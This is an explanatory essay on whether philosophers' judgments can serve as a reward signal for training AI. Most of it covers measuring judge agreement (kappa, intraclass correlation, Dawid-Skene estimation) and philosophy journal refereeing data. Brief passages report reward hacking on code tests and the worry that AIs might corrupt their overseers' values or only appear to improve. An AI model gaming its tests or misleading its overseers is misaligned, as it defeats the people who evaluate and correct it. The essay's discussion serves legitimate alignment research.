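# Can professional philosophers' judgments serve as a reward signal for AI?

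## How a philosopher's judgment becomes a reward

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Developers then train them further with a reward signal, a score used to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. A computer program can compute this score for some tasks, but for others developers have to ask people to read the outputs and say which is better.

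Philosophy has no answer key for questions such as what knowledge is, whether anyone acts freely, or what people owe to strangers and animals, so nobody can mark an AI's answers the way a teacher marks arithmetic. Professional philosophers are the obvious judges, but they disagree about the answers and often about whether a given paper is any good, and their views may depend on where they studied and who taught them. A signal this noisy and socially shaped might train a system towards philosophical insight, or it might mostly train it to write the way the profession currently likes.

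### From one preference to a trained system

*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026), a paper on aligning language models' reasoning with that of experts, uses the example question "Should we fear death?" Suppose a developer asks a model this question twice and gets two different answers, because the model picks its words partly at random. In answer A, death is worth fearing because it takes away the good years a person would otherwise have had. In answer B, which follows the ancient philosopher Epicurus, death is not worth fearing because once we are dead there is nobody left to suffer the loss. A philosopher reads both and marks A as better.

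Unless the developer also asks for the philosopher's reasons, the training data contains only the question, the two answers and her choice of A. That record would be the same whether she agreed with A, thought both conclusions defensible but noticed that B skipped a well-known objection, or just found A easier to read.

The developer gathers many such comparisons, but a system in training produces far more answers than any group of philosophers could read. The developer therefore uses the philosophers' comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which output a judge would prefer. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI systems that work through problems in steps, describes the reward model as a scalable, automated judge. It takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The developer adjusts it, using a standard statistical model of paired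 comparisons, until answers the philosophers preferred tend to get higher numbers than those they rejected.

The philosophers take no part in the last stage. The system writes a new answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the system slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats many times, on questions the philosophers may never have seen. If one of those questions is whether a person can consent to having their memories erased, the reward model extrapolates its score from the philosophers' preferences on other topics, such as death, promises and free will. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the system directly on the recorded preferences, which *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* reports gives similar results. Even then, the information about which answers are good still comes from the philosophers.

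### Where a computer can supply the reward

In mathematics and programming, a developer can often get the reward from a program instead of human judges. A proof checker determines whether each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it, and a software test runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training on such checkable rewards as the predominant approach for the strongest reasoning systems, but adds that it is largely confined to areas like mathematics and code, where a program has access to an independently known correct answer.

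Automatic checks can also fail. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives the example of reward hacking, in which systems get round the tests on their code instead of solving the problem. But a programmer who suspects this can write a stricter test, which the code will either pass or fail. A philosopher who suspects that an answer only sounds profound has no stricter test to run, though she can reread the answer or ask a colleague.

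Researchers have tried to extend the method to subjects without a checker. Some approaches reward a model for answers it gives confidently, or gives repeatedly over many attempts. On the question about death, a model that gave the Epicurean answer in 95 of 100 attempts would earn a high reward for it, whether or not it was right. Other approaches, including the one in *Native Reasoning Models*, start from a reference answer and reward reasoning that leads towards it. In philosophy, someone would first have to write the reference answer, using the judgment the method was supposed to replace.

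Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who is writing in a personal capacity, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single, clearly defined number. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics, evaluators can use experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, one of his main examples, they can only think and argue about the work, and no later answer settles who was right. He thinks humans have a fairly weak record of evaluating such work, but he grants that thinking provides some signal and that philosophy has made progress.

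Carlsmith later came to think that philosophy is harder to evaluate than most other conceptual fields. A forecast about 2030 is hard to grade today, but anyone can grade the same forecaster's claims about last year. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), he points out that philosophy, and ethics above all, never gets feedback of this kind. People can watch a consensus form, but that doesn't show that the consensus is correct.

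### Why anyone wants an AI that reasons well about philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, made the longest-standing argument against leaving philosophy out of AI development, which a developer might reasonably do if the reward is so hard to obtain. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) starts from the premise that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. People could answer those questions in advance and build the answers into the AI. They could solve metaphilosophy, by which Dai means coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into the AI. Or the AI could learn to reason philosophically from humans, and a reward signal made from philosophers' preferences is one way of attempting this. Dai also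 lists two suggestions from other people: a very long pause in technological progress for reflection, and AIs that stay under their users' control while those users work out the answers. He thought commercial competition and the difficulty of coordinating made it hard to reach any of these outcomes without something going wrong.

Readers of the post questioned its premise. One suggested that a pretty good future might require much less philosophy than the best possible future. Wei Dai conceded a significant chance that we get lucky in this way, but did not want to rely on it. Another reader was most hopeful about AIs that stay under human control, since overseers who cared about philosophy could then take it up later with the AI's help. Wei Dai replied that AIs might corrupt those overseers' values in the meantime, deliberately or by accident. The exchange did not settle the matter, which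 depends largely on how much, if at all, a controllable AI could help with philosophy.

Carlsmith's argument relies less on speculation about the far future. He says philosophers' work includes working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases, and that advanced AIs will meet such cases constantly. His main example is manipulation. An AI that could predict people's reactions much better than any teacher or advertiser can would have to know where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and existing philosophy has no well-developed account of this. The AI could not always ask, because the situation might be too complicated to explain, there might be no time, or its phrasing might determine the answer.

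He also limits the claim to a smaller set of cases, in which a philosophical mistake would be both serious and hard to reverse. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people or lie about its motives. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, usually without disaster, and an AI that is unsure can often consult someone.

AI safety research gives a more immediate reason. Many researchers hope AI systems will do much of the work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some of that work is experimental, but some is conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, such as judging arguments that a system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes "fuzzy tasks" that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.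 It argues that AI systems doing such tasks could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if none of them were trying to sabotage the work.

Another of Wei Dai's posts, *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares philosophy with drawing hands. When he wrote it, image generators still drew hands with four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, and developers could always photograph more hands. He argued that philosophy also lacks good training material, but that bad arguments are much harder to spot than extra fingers and nobody can produce more good philosophy on demand. AI-drawn hands did get a lot better, as he later noted, which fits his diagnosis. His argument mostly answers a commenter who asked why philosophical competence would not simply emerge from the existing literature plus human evaluation, and who expected that people would easily notice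 if it did not.

Wei Dai worried more that AIs would only appear to improve. In the comments on the same Effective Altruism Forum post, he wrote that almost nobody trusted AIs to do philosophy because they were so plainly bad at it, and that many more people might trust them if they seemed to get better without really doing so. AIs now seem much better at philosophy than they did then. In 2025, Carlsmith rated the leading systems above most smart undergraduates. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, places them below doctoral students but above most undergraduates. Both ratings are impressions formed by reading the systems' output, so they cannot rule out that the improvement is only apparent.

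### Conclusions, arguments and whole papers

So far "the better answer" has meant several different things. A developer can ask a philosopher to judge a conclusion, such as whether death is bad for the person who dies. The developer can also ask her to judge an argument, such as whether death cannot harm the dead because they feel nothing. She might reject that inference but still accept the Epicurean conclusion, or admire the inference but think the conclusion false. She can also judge a whole paper, including whether the question was worth asking, whether the author has said anything new, and whether the paper deals fairly with earlier work.

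If the developer asks philosophers to grade conclusions, the reward would push the system towards whatever those philosophers already believe. Bentham's Bulldog therefore proposes that philosophers grade how well AIs reason and, as far as possible, ignore whether they agree with the conclusions, though a sufficiently absurd conclusion still counts as evidence that the reasoning went wrong. The proposal relies on the claim that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, many people can tell that Derek Parfit, a celebrated twentieth-century moral philosopher, did excellent work, even though they couldn't match it. If so, philosophers could train AIs somewhat better than themselves, those AIs could grade the next generation, and so on. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers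 to important moral questions.

The same essay raises the possibility that an ideal Kantian, who grounds ethics in duty, might reason just as well as an ideal utilitarian, who grounds it in total well-being. A reward for good reasoning would then favour neither, and training could make AIs more skilful without bringing them closer to agreement or to the truth. Carlsmith thinks philosophers agree reasonably well about what counts as top-quality work, and much more than they agree about the answers, but he still finds the remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism.

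Whole papers are the hardest to use as training material, because each verdict takes hours and covers many qualities at once. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley are nonetheless running a contest, announced in *AI philosophy competition*, in which philosophers will judge paper-length essays that entrants produce with AI. Each essay comes with a report on the method. Twelve philosophers, including David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, have so far agreed to judge. Submissions close on 31 October 2026. The winners will show what this committee values, but a dozen people choosing three winners will produce very little data for a reward model.

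### Consistent judges and correct judges

A philosopher's verdict, whatever she is judging, can lack reliability or validity, and the two problems have different remedies. Reliability is how consistently different judges, or one judge at two times, give the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how closely a verdict tracks what it is supposed to measure, which here is philosophical quality or truth. If two managers scored applicants for an accounting job by the firmness of their handshakes, with a little practice they would give nearly identical scores, so their reliability would be high. But the scores would have little validity, because a handshake is almost no guide to who can keep accounts.

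High agreement with an expert can be mistaken for evidence that the expert is right. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* describes repeatedly adjusting a set of automated checks to fit an expert's view of good reasoning. The checks then matched the expert's verdicts on new written test cases 91% of the time. This shows that the checks copied the expert well, but it doesn't show whether the expert was right, because the checks could have matched a consistent expert with poor judgment just as often.

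It is unclear what validity should be measured against in philosophy. Carlsmith suspects that some philosophical questions, particularly in ethics, have no objectively correct answer, and that the aim should be philosophy of the kind humans would endorse on reflection. A philosopher's quick preference between two answers can differ from what the same philosopher would endorse after long reflection, so human judges could fail to meet this standard even though it is a human one. Carlsmith also accepts that different people might reach different conclusions on reflection.

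Errors also differ in whether averaging reduces them. Idiosyncratic noise is error peculiar to one judge on one occasion, as when a philosopher misreads a premise because she is tired. Such errors tend to cancel out, so a developer can reduce them by hiring more philosophers and averaging their judgments. Averaging does not remove shared error, which affects all the judges in the same way. If passengers read the time from a station clock that runs ten minutes fast, their average answer will be about ten minutes fast however many of them are asked.

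One commenter on Wei Dai's post describes how a whole school of philosophy might be in the passengers' position. They imagine an AI that answers the question of how we know whether something is true in the manner of the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, with talk of instability in language and endlessly deferred meaning. Philosophers in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments and prizes explicit argument, would call the answer bad philosophy. If the AI answered in terms of evidence and logic instead, Derrida's followers would say the same. A panel drawn from either camp would give highly consistent verdicts, and a reward model trained on them would score answers by the camp's tastes as if those were measures of quality. The members of at least one panel must share an error, and their agreement with each other would not reveal it.

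A developer can estimate the noise in philosophers' judgments without knowing which answer is right, by showing the same pair to a second philosopher or to the same philosopher a month later. To detect errors that philosophers share, the developer has to compare their judgments with ground truth, which philosophy mostly lacks, or with the judgments of people who have different training and tastes.

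## Measuring reliability when nobody has the answers

Suppose a developer asks two philosophers to accept or reject the same 100 short arguments as training material, and they agree on 85. They would agree on about 50 if they tossed coins, so the developer first has to work out how much of the agreement is due to chance.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement after allowing for chance. The numbers in this table come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), but here the judges are philosophers.

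| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| **A rejects** | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| **Total** | 46 | 54 | 100 |

A accepts 49% of the arguments and B accepts 46%. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 22.5% of the arguments (0.49 × 0.46) and both reject 27.5% (0.51 × 0.54), so they would agree on 50% by chance. They actually agree on 85%, which is 35 points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 35/50, or 0.70. In general, kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement.

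Kappa can be low despite high agreement when the judges reject nearly everything. Suppose two philosophers, A and B, judge 100 arguments. Both reject 80, both accept 5, and they disagree on 15. They agree on 85%, but because A rejects 90% and B rejects 85%, they would agree on 78% by chance, and kappa is only 0.32. In a more extreme case, both reject 90 arguments, and each accepts five that the other rejects. They agree on 90%, but kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

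*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in real data, though there the judges approved nearly everything. Two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed in 53 cases on whether the dog was fit to breed, but kappa was only 0.18. The researchers then altered the numbers so that the specialists still agreed in 53 cases, but about equally often on "yes" and "no", and kappa rose to 0.77.

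Statisticians disagree about the remedy. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic instead of kappa. It is about 0.90 in the case where the two philosophers never accept the same argument. That figure would mislead a developer who wanted to reward the arguments both philosophers liked, because there are none. Kowalska and colleagues supplement kappa, for example by reporting agreement on each verdict separately. Their specialists had 94% agreement on passing a dog and only 22% on failing one. The two philosophers would have 95% agreement on rejection and 0% on acceptance, so the developer could see that the problem is with acceptance. The choice of measure can make a large difference in practice. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013) reports 0.16 for kappa and 0.63 for another alternative on the same referee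 reports.

Kappa depends on the material as well as the judges. If two judges each recognise 95% of good arguments and 95% of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently, their kappa is 0.81 when half the arguments are good but 0.45 when only one in twenty is. A developer can avoid much of this problem by asking philosophers to choose between two answers shown in random order. Each philosopher will then choose the first answer about half the time, so chance agreement is always close to 50%.

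Kappa can be low even when philosophers are perfect at spotting fatal flaws. Suppose 20 of the 100 arguments have a fatal flaw, and every philosopher spots and rejects all 20. They judge the other 80 by personal taste, and each accepts about half. Two of these philosophers will agree on all 20 flawed arguments and on about 40 of the rest, which gives 60% agreement and a kappa of 0.17. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found the same average kappa for journal referees. Referees surely miss some flaws, but we couldn't tell that from kappa alone. It would help to ask philosophers separately whether an argument is flawed and whether they like it.

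### Scores and the spread of the material

If the philosophers give marks out of 100 instead of accepting or rejecting, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out the standard model, in which each mark is the overall average plus three adjustments: one for the essay, one for how generous the judge is in general, and one for everything else, such as the judge's mood or a particular dislike of this essay. Each adjustment contributes some of the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) in the marks. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the essays.

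Suppose differences between the essays contribute 34 units of variance to the scores, differences in the judges' generosity contribute 16, and everything else contributes 50. The intraclass correlation is then 34/100, or 0.34, the same as the average that Bornmann and colleagues report for journal referees. If the developer only needs to rank the essays, and every judge marks all of them, she can leave out generosity because it doesn't affect the ranking. The correlation then rises to 34/84, or 0.40. Comparisons between two answers also remove the effect of generosity, because the same philosopher judges both.

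The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the essays, so it depends on which essays are graded. Suppose the judges' generosity and the remainder always contribute a combined variance of 66. If the essays are a mixture of first-year coursework and published papers, they might contribute 200, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.75. If they are all published papers, they might contribute only 10, and the correlation falls to 0.13. Philosophers could therefore look unreliable when they grade the best AI systems simply because the answers are all of similar quality.

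*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a common reliability coefficient can be badly misleading about a judge's accuracy. Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' output, and Zhu had one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, check short science answers against ten-point checklists. He knew the right verdicts because he had constructed the answers himself. The coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the right ones. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.7%, Zhu could move the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing how much the answers varied.

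He also found that mistakes can raise the coefficient. If the model's errors had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have been about 0.47, but they clustered on particular questions and answers, and this repetition looked like consistency. Similarly, if a philosopher marked an essay down for clarity, originality and rigour because she disliked the author's style, her three marks would agree closely.

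### What more judges can and cannot buy

Averaging several judges' marks leaves the differences between essays as they were, but it divides the variance of the judges' independent errors by the number of judges. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula separately in 1910. With an r of 0.34, two judges have a combined reliability of 0.68/1.34, or 0.51, and ten judges have 3.4/4.06, or 0.84. The first few extra judges help most, and it would take 18 judges to reach 0.90.

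Reliability also limits validity. Classical test theory, the standard theory of measurement error in psychology, divides each mark into a "true score" and a random error. The name is misleading here, because the true score is only the average mark an essay would get from infinitely many similar judges. If those judges all overrate obscure prose, an obscure essay's true score will be too high.

One judge's marks have a correlation of √r with the true score. If the random errors are unrelated to quality, the marks' correlation with quality is √r times the true score's correlation with quality. No correlation can exceed 1, so the marks' correlation with quality is at most √r.

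| Judges | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits, and judges could fall far below them. Suppose philosophers' shared preferences correlated only 0.5 with quality. A single philosopher's marks would then have a correlation of 0.29 with quality, and the average of ten philosophers' marks would have a correlation of 0.46. Averaging a thousand philosophers' marks would bring the correlation very close to 0.5, but not above it.

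The ceiling also assumes that the judges are interchangeable. If two philosophers' marks have a correlation of 0.34, one philosopher's marks could correlate perfectly with quality while the other's correlate with it at only 0.34. The ceiling of 0.58 would then be too low for the first philosopher. Low agreement therefore limits how good typical members of a panel can be, but an individual member could still be exceptional.

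### From agreement to accuracy

It is easier to see how little agreement reveals about correctness if we take questions with a right answer, yes or no, with each answer right half the time. Let each of two judges be right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, because on a yes/no question two wrong judges give the same answer. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 1 − 2a(1 − a). If their errors have a correlation of ρ, they disagree less often, and the probability of agreement becomes

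1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − ρ).

This single equation has two unknowns, so a developer who observes only the agreement can't solve it. Suppose two philosophers agree on 62% of questions. All of these combinations fit:

| Accuracy of each judge | Correlation between their errors |
|---|---|
| 74.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.24 |

The judges in the first row do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. Those in the last row do no better than chance, but they agree more often than independent guessers would because something irrelevant sways them both, such as a preference for the writing style they were taught. The equation also gives the same result if we replace a with 1 − a, so two judges who were right only 25.5% of the time would also agree on 62% of cases.

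A correlation of 0.24 is not especially high for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) checked nine language-model judges against known answers on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. With that correlation, two judges who were each right half the time on yes-or-no questions would agree about 70% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

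Shared errors also distort judges' grades. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a model acting as judge consistently overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

### Estimating each judge's accuracy from the votes

A third judge makes it possible to work out each judge's accuracy, provided their errors are independent and all three do better than chance. Suppose Anna and Ben agree on 74% of questions, Anna and Clara on 66%, and Ben and Clara on 62%. Only accuracies of 90% for Anna, 80% for Ben and 70% for Clara fit these figures. Anna's accuracy is the highest because she agrees most with the other two.

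Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, turned this idea into a general method. They were interested in patient records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true response may be unavailable. Statisticians call this latent-class estimation, because the true category of each item is latent, or hidden. For a panel of philosophers judging arguments, the procedure would be:

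1. Take the majority verdict on each argument as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Compare each philosopher with these guesses, and estimate how often she accepts bad arguments and rejects good ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each argument is good, so that more accurate philosophers count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The third step can change the weights a lot. If a philosopher who is right 90% of the time accepts an argument, the odds that it is good are multiplied by nine, compared with 1.5 for a philosopher who is right 60% of the time. The developer ends up with a probability that each argument is good and a set of error rates for each philosopher, even though nobody supplied the answers.

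The method multiplies these factors together, which is correct only if the philosophers' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Suppose half of all arguments are good, and three philosophers who are each right 70% of the time accept the same argument. If their errors are independent, the probability that the argument is good is 93%. If all three studied with the same teacher and always make the same mistakes, the second and third verdicts add no information, and the probability is still 70%.

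Rival schools of philosophy violate the assumption completely. Suppose a panel has seven philosophers from one school and five from another, all of them always vote with their own school, and the schools disagree on 30 of the 100 arguments. The majority verdict always follows the larger school, so step 2 gives its members an accuracy of 100% and the other five an accuracy of 70%. Step 3 doesn't change the verdicts, and the procedure stops. The developer receives near-certain verdicts on all 100 arguments and low ratings for five of her judges. If she had hired three more philosophers from the smaller school, the procedure would have given the opposite verdict on all 30 disputed arguments.

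The larger school does not always win. If its seven members followed the school line only 70% of the time while the other five always followed theirs, the five would usually win the vote on disputed arguments. The procedure would then count their consistency as expertise and treat them as the accurate judges.

A careful developer could notice that, in the first example, the five supposedly weak judges all go wrong on exactly the same 30 arguments, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. She could conclude that her panel contains two camps, but she couldn't tell from the votes which camp was right, or whether either was.

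### Checking judges without an answer key

More recent methods are designed to weaken the independence assumption. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) extends latent-class estimation to a language model that judges the same item several times and tends to repeat its mistakes. This method can sometimes estimate the model's error rates without any known answers, but the results depend more heavily on the right statistical description of how the errors arise, and the paper documents how a simpler description fails. To apply the method to philosophers, the developer would have to decide in advance how much of their agreement comes from shared training and how much from seeing the same truth, which is what she wanted to find out.

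In *Paper scoring through individual reviewer quality estimates for Open Peer Review* (2025), Zahorodnii, van den Bosch and colleagues used data from a 2023 neuroscience conference to grade each reviewer by how close her scores came to the average score for the same abstracts. They then gave the closer reviewers more weight. With only a few reviews per abstract, this predicted the community average better than a simple mean did, reducing the average squared error from 0.055 to 0.046. They openly use the community average as a stand-in for true quality. A reviewer who noticed a serious flaw that everyone else had missed would get a worse grade for it, so the method seems better suited to finding typical philosophers than unusually perceptive ones.

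Another option is to test philosophers on questions that have known answers, such as whether a formal proof is valid, and assume they are equally accurate on questions that don't. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against this for language-model judges, because a judge's error rate can depend on the material. The paper recommends correcting a judge's verdicts only where the test covered the same kind of material, and otherwise reporting a range of possible results. The warning probably applies to people too. A logician who never misses an invalid proof may not be especially good at judging whether death is bad for the person who dies, and testing them on proofs would not reveal this.

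Some conclusions need no assumptions about how errors arise. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses the fact that two judges who disagree about whether an answer is correct cannot both be right. If two philosophers agree on 62% of yes/no questions, as ours do, at least one must be wrong on the other 38%. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 81%, however their errors are related. If the developer had required an average of 90%, she would know that the pair had failed, but not which of them was to blame.

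Agreement doesn't support a similar argument. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that two judges who agree completely might both be perfect or might share a mistaken view of the answers, and we can't tell which by logic alone. Reinstein (2025), in *Unjournal data update*, argues that high agreement between experts who evaluate research should still raise our confidence somewhat, even though they may share prejudices. That seems right when the evaluators come from different backgrounds, since they are then less likely to share prejudices.

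Even the argument from disagreement works only if the question has a right answer. When two philosophers disagree about whether an argument is valid, one of them has made a mistake, but neither may be mistaken if they disagree about which of two sound papers is more interesting. The developer would be wrong to treat that second kind of disagreement as evidence that they are unreliable.

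## How far journal referees agree

Philosophy journals already collect the kind of data the developer needs. When a paper looks promising, the editor sends it to two specialists, who each recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. A single journal could supply hundreds of pairs of recommendations a year. PJIP, a project that surveys philosophy journals, counted 897 submissions to the journal Ergo in 2023, and according to Ergo's *Peer Review Policy*, about a third of submissions go to outside referees.

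### What philosophers know about their own referees

There is no established kappa or intraclass correlation for agreement between philosophy referees. Lee and Schunn, a philosopher and a psychologist who studied bias in peer review, surveyed the editors of general philosophy journals. But the reviews and decisions they analysed came from a 2007 cognitive science conference.

Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, has probably come closest to measuring how far philosophy referees agree. As a managing editor of Ergo, he analysed the journal's records in a series of blog posts. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, reported one of them under the title "How Bad Is Reviewer 2, Actually?", which refers to an old joke that the second referee is always the nasty one. But harshness is different from agreement. If first and second referees each reject half the papers, neither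 group is harsher, but they could be rejecting the same half or opposite halves. *Dear Reviewer 2*, a study of the political science journal Political Behavior, examined both. Second referees there were no more negative than the others and no more at odds with them, but third referees were more likely to give a verdict well below everyone else's.

Weisberg also compared men and women who refereed for Ergo. According to Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017), women recommended rejection or major revisions somewhat more often, but a gap at least that large would appear about 31% of the time even if men and women didn't differ. Tom Hurka, a philosopher who had edited a journal, suggested in reply that younger referees are tougher than older ones. Weisberg had wanted to test that too but didn't yet have the data.

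Philosophers' own accounts suggest that referees often disagree. In *Reply to the Reviewers*, Kaspers addresses two referees who had disagreed about his work. He argues that philosophers have little shared evidence for testing a theory, so a referee who asks whether it is true ends up asking whether she agrees with it, which may depend on her intellectual tastes. Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023) quotes a philosopher who thinks referees give too much weight to judgments that are often idiosyncratic. He wants referees to say whether they expect most other experts to share their verdict. A developer could easily add that question to each comparison, and the answers would help separate a philosopher's personal dislikes from defects the philosopher expects most other experts to see.

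### How editors' decisions change the figures

Even if Ergo published every pair of reports it had, the kappa would be hard to interpret, because editors decide which papers get two reports. They reject about two thirds of submissions without consulting referees (desk rejection), because they think these papers have less than a 50% chance of acceptance. They normally need two reports on the rest, but may reject a paper after one negative report without waiting for the second.

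Suppose a journal with these rules receives 300 papers and its editors desk-reject 200, all of which referees would also have rejected. The other 100 go out to review. Two referees would both favour 20 of them, both reject 40 and disagree about 40, and the first referee would be the negative one in half of the disagreements. On 30 of the 40 papers that both would reject, the first report convinces the editor to reject the paper without getting a second.

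| Papers counted | Both favourable | Disagree | Both reject | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 20 | 40 | 240 | 87% | 0.42 |
| The 100 sent to referees | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60% | 0.17 |
| The 70 with two reports | 20 | 40 | 10 | 43% | −0.17 |

The referees are equally good in every row, but the journal's records would contain only the last row, which would make philosophers seem to agree less often than chance. The result depends on how editors decide when to stop. If the editor had stopped after a random half of the negative first reports, kappa would have been 0.16, almost the same as for the full 100. Ergo's policy leaves this decision to the editor, so nobody could correct the figure without knowing how each editor uses the rule.

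In August 2024 Ergo also dropped "major revisions" from the verdicts that referees can give, leaving only acceptance, minor revisions and rejection. One of its managing editors explained, in an email quoted in Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates "Major Revisions" Option for Editors and Referees* (2024), that the journal would now reject even very promising papers if they needed substantial work. If one referee would once have chosen "major revisions" and another "reject", both will now choose "reject" and appear to agree. A developer who pooled verdicts from before and after the change would also give the same label to promising papers and hopeless ones.

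Some papers may never have a second referee. In a survey by the American Philosophical Association, authors who had submitted to the *Journal of Philosophy* reported an average of 1.5 reviewers per submission. These authors are not typical, since 22% of their submissions were accepted, far above the journal's usual rate.

Many papers get further independent verdicts, because authors usually submit rejected papers to another journal. Weisberg points out that several people have often reviewed a paper before it is published, and that their opinions stay private. Their reports would be very useful for measuring agreement, but each journal keeps its own.

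### What an acceptance or a rejection records

The Journal of Philosophy, one of the most selective in the field, received 403 submissions in the first half of 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), by 1 July the editors had desk-rejected 192 of them, rejected 63 with comments, invited revisions of nine and accepted one. Another 30 had failed an initial check or been withdrawn by their authors, and 108 were still pending.

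One acceptance in 403 understates the journal's acceptance rate, because papers usually go through at least one round of revision before they are accepted. Alyssa Timin, its managing editor, replied in September that the journal had accepted about 25 papers so far that year, most of them submitted in 2024. The philosopher David Wallace suggested that figures from the journal Ethics were a better guide. Ethics received 510 papers in 2022. By April 2024 it had decided on all but one and accepted ten, or 2%.

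These journals have so few places that a rejection is weak evidence of a paper's quality. One philosopher in the same discussion had received reports from a leading specialist journal in which both referees said the paper would be acceptable elsewhere. Charles Pigden, who has refereed for 55 journals, said he recommends rejecting about half of the papers he is sent, a much lower rate than the journals' own. In *How to Read Rejection*, Rupert explains on behalf of the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science that referees advise the editors but don't decide, so a paper can be rejected even if the referees liked it.

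A paper's chance of acceptance also depends on when it is submitted. Timin told an author that papers submitted to the Journal of Philosophy in 2025 had a slightly lower chance than those submitted the year before. The journal then closed to new submissions in January 2026 to work through a backlog of accepted papers, and planned to reopen in August. Neither change had anything to do with the quality of submissions. A developer who used journal decisions as labels would partly be training the reward model on how much space a journal had that year. Referees' recommendations would be better labels than editors' final decisions, although they also depend on the referee's idea of what the journal publishes.

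### Agreement in other fields

Philosophy has no figure of its own for referee agreement, so other fields have to serve as a rough guide. The meta-analysis by Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel combined 70 coefficients from 48 studies and found the averages used as examples in the previous section, 0.34 for the intraclass correlation and 0.17 for kappa. Larger studies tended to report lower agreement, so these averages may be somewhat too high. scriptorium's *Reviewer Archetypes*, a guide to software that simulates referees, cites the kappa of 0.17 as a reason to make its simulated referees disagree, since four that agreed would be less realistic.

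Agreement varies by field, but none of the figures is high. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer, three finance professors, cite a correlation of 0.28 between referees' recommendations at a major finance conference. *Reproducible peer review* describes 179 pairs of reviews at a neuroscience journal. In these, 61% of the verdicts were favourable, and the referees agreed little more often than they would have by chance.

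*Does your paper or the draw of the referee matter more?*, a summary of the finance research, notes that where referees agree, they may be responding to a paper's writing style or how exciting it is rather than to its quality.

A low kappa does not necessarily mean that a field has no objective standards. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* argues that kappa cannot detect, from peer review data, whether mathematics is special in this respect. We might expect mathematicians to agree much more than anyone else, since a proof is either valid or not. One likely reason this doesn't show up in kappa is that mathematical referees, like referees in philosophy, also have to decide whether a paper is interesting enough to publish.

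### When two committees judge the same paper

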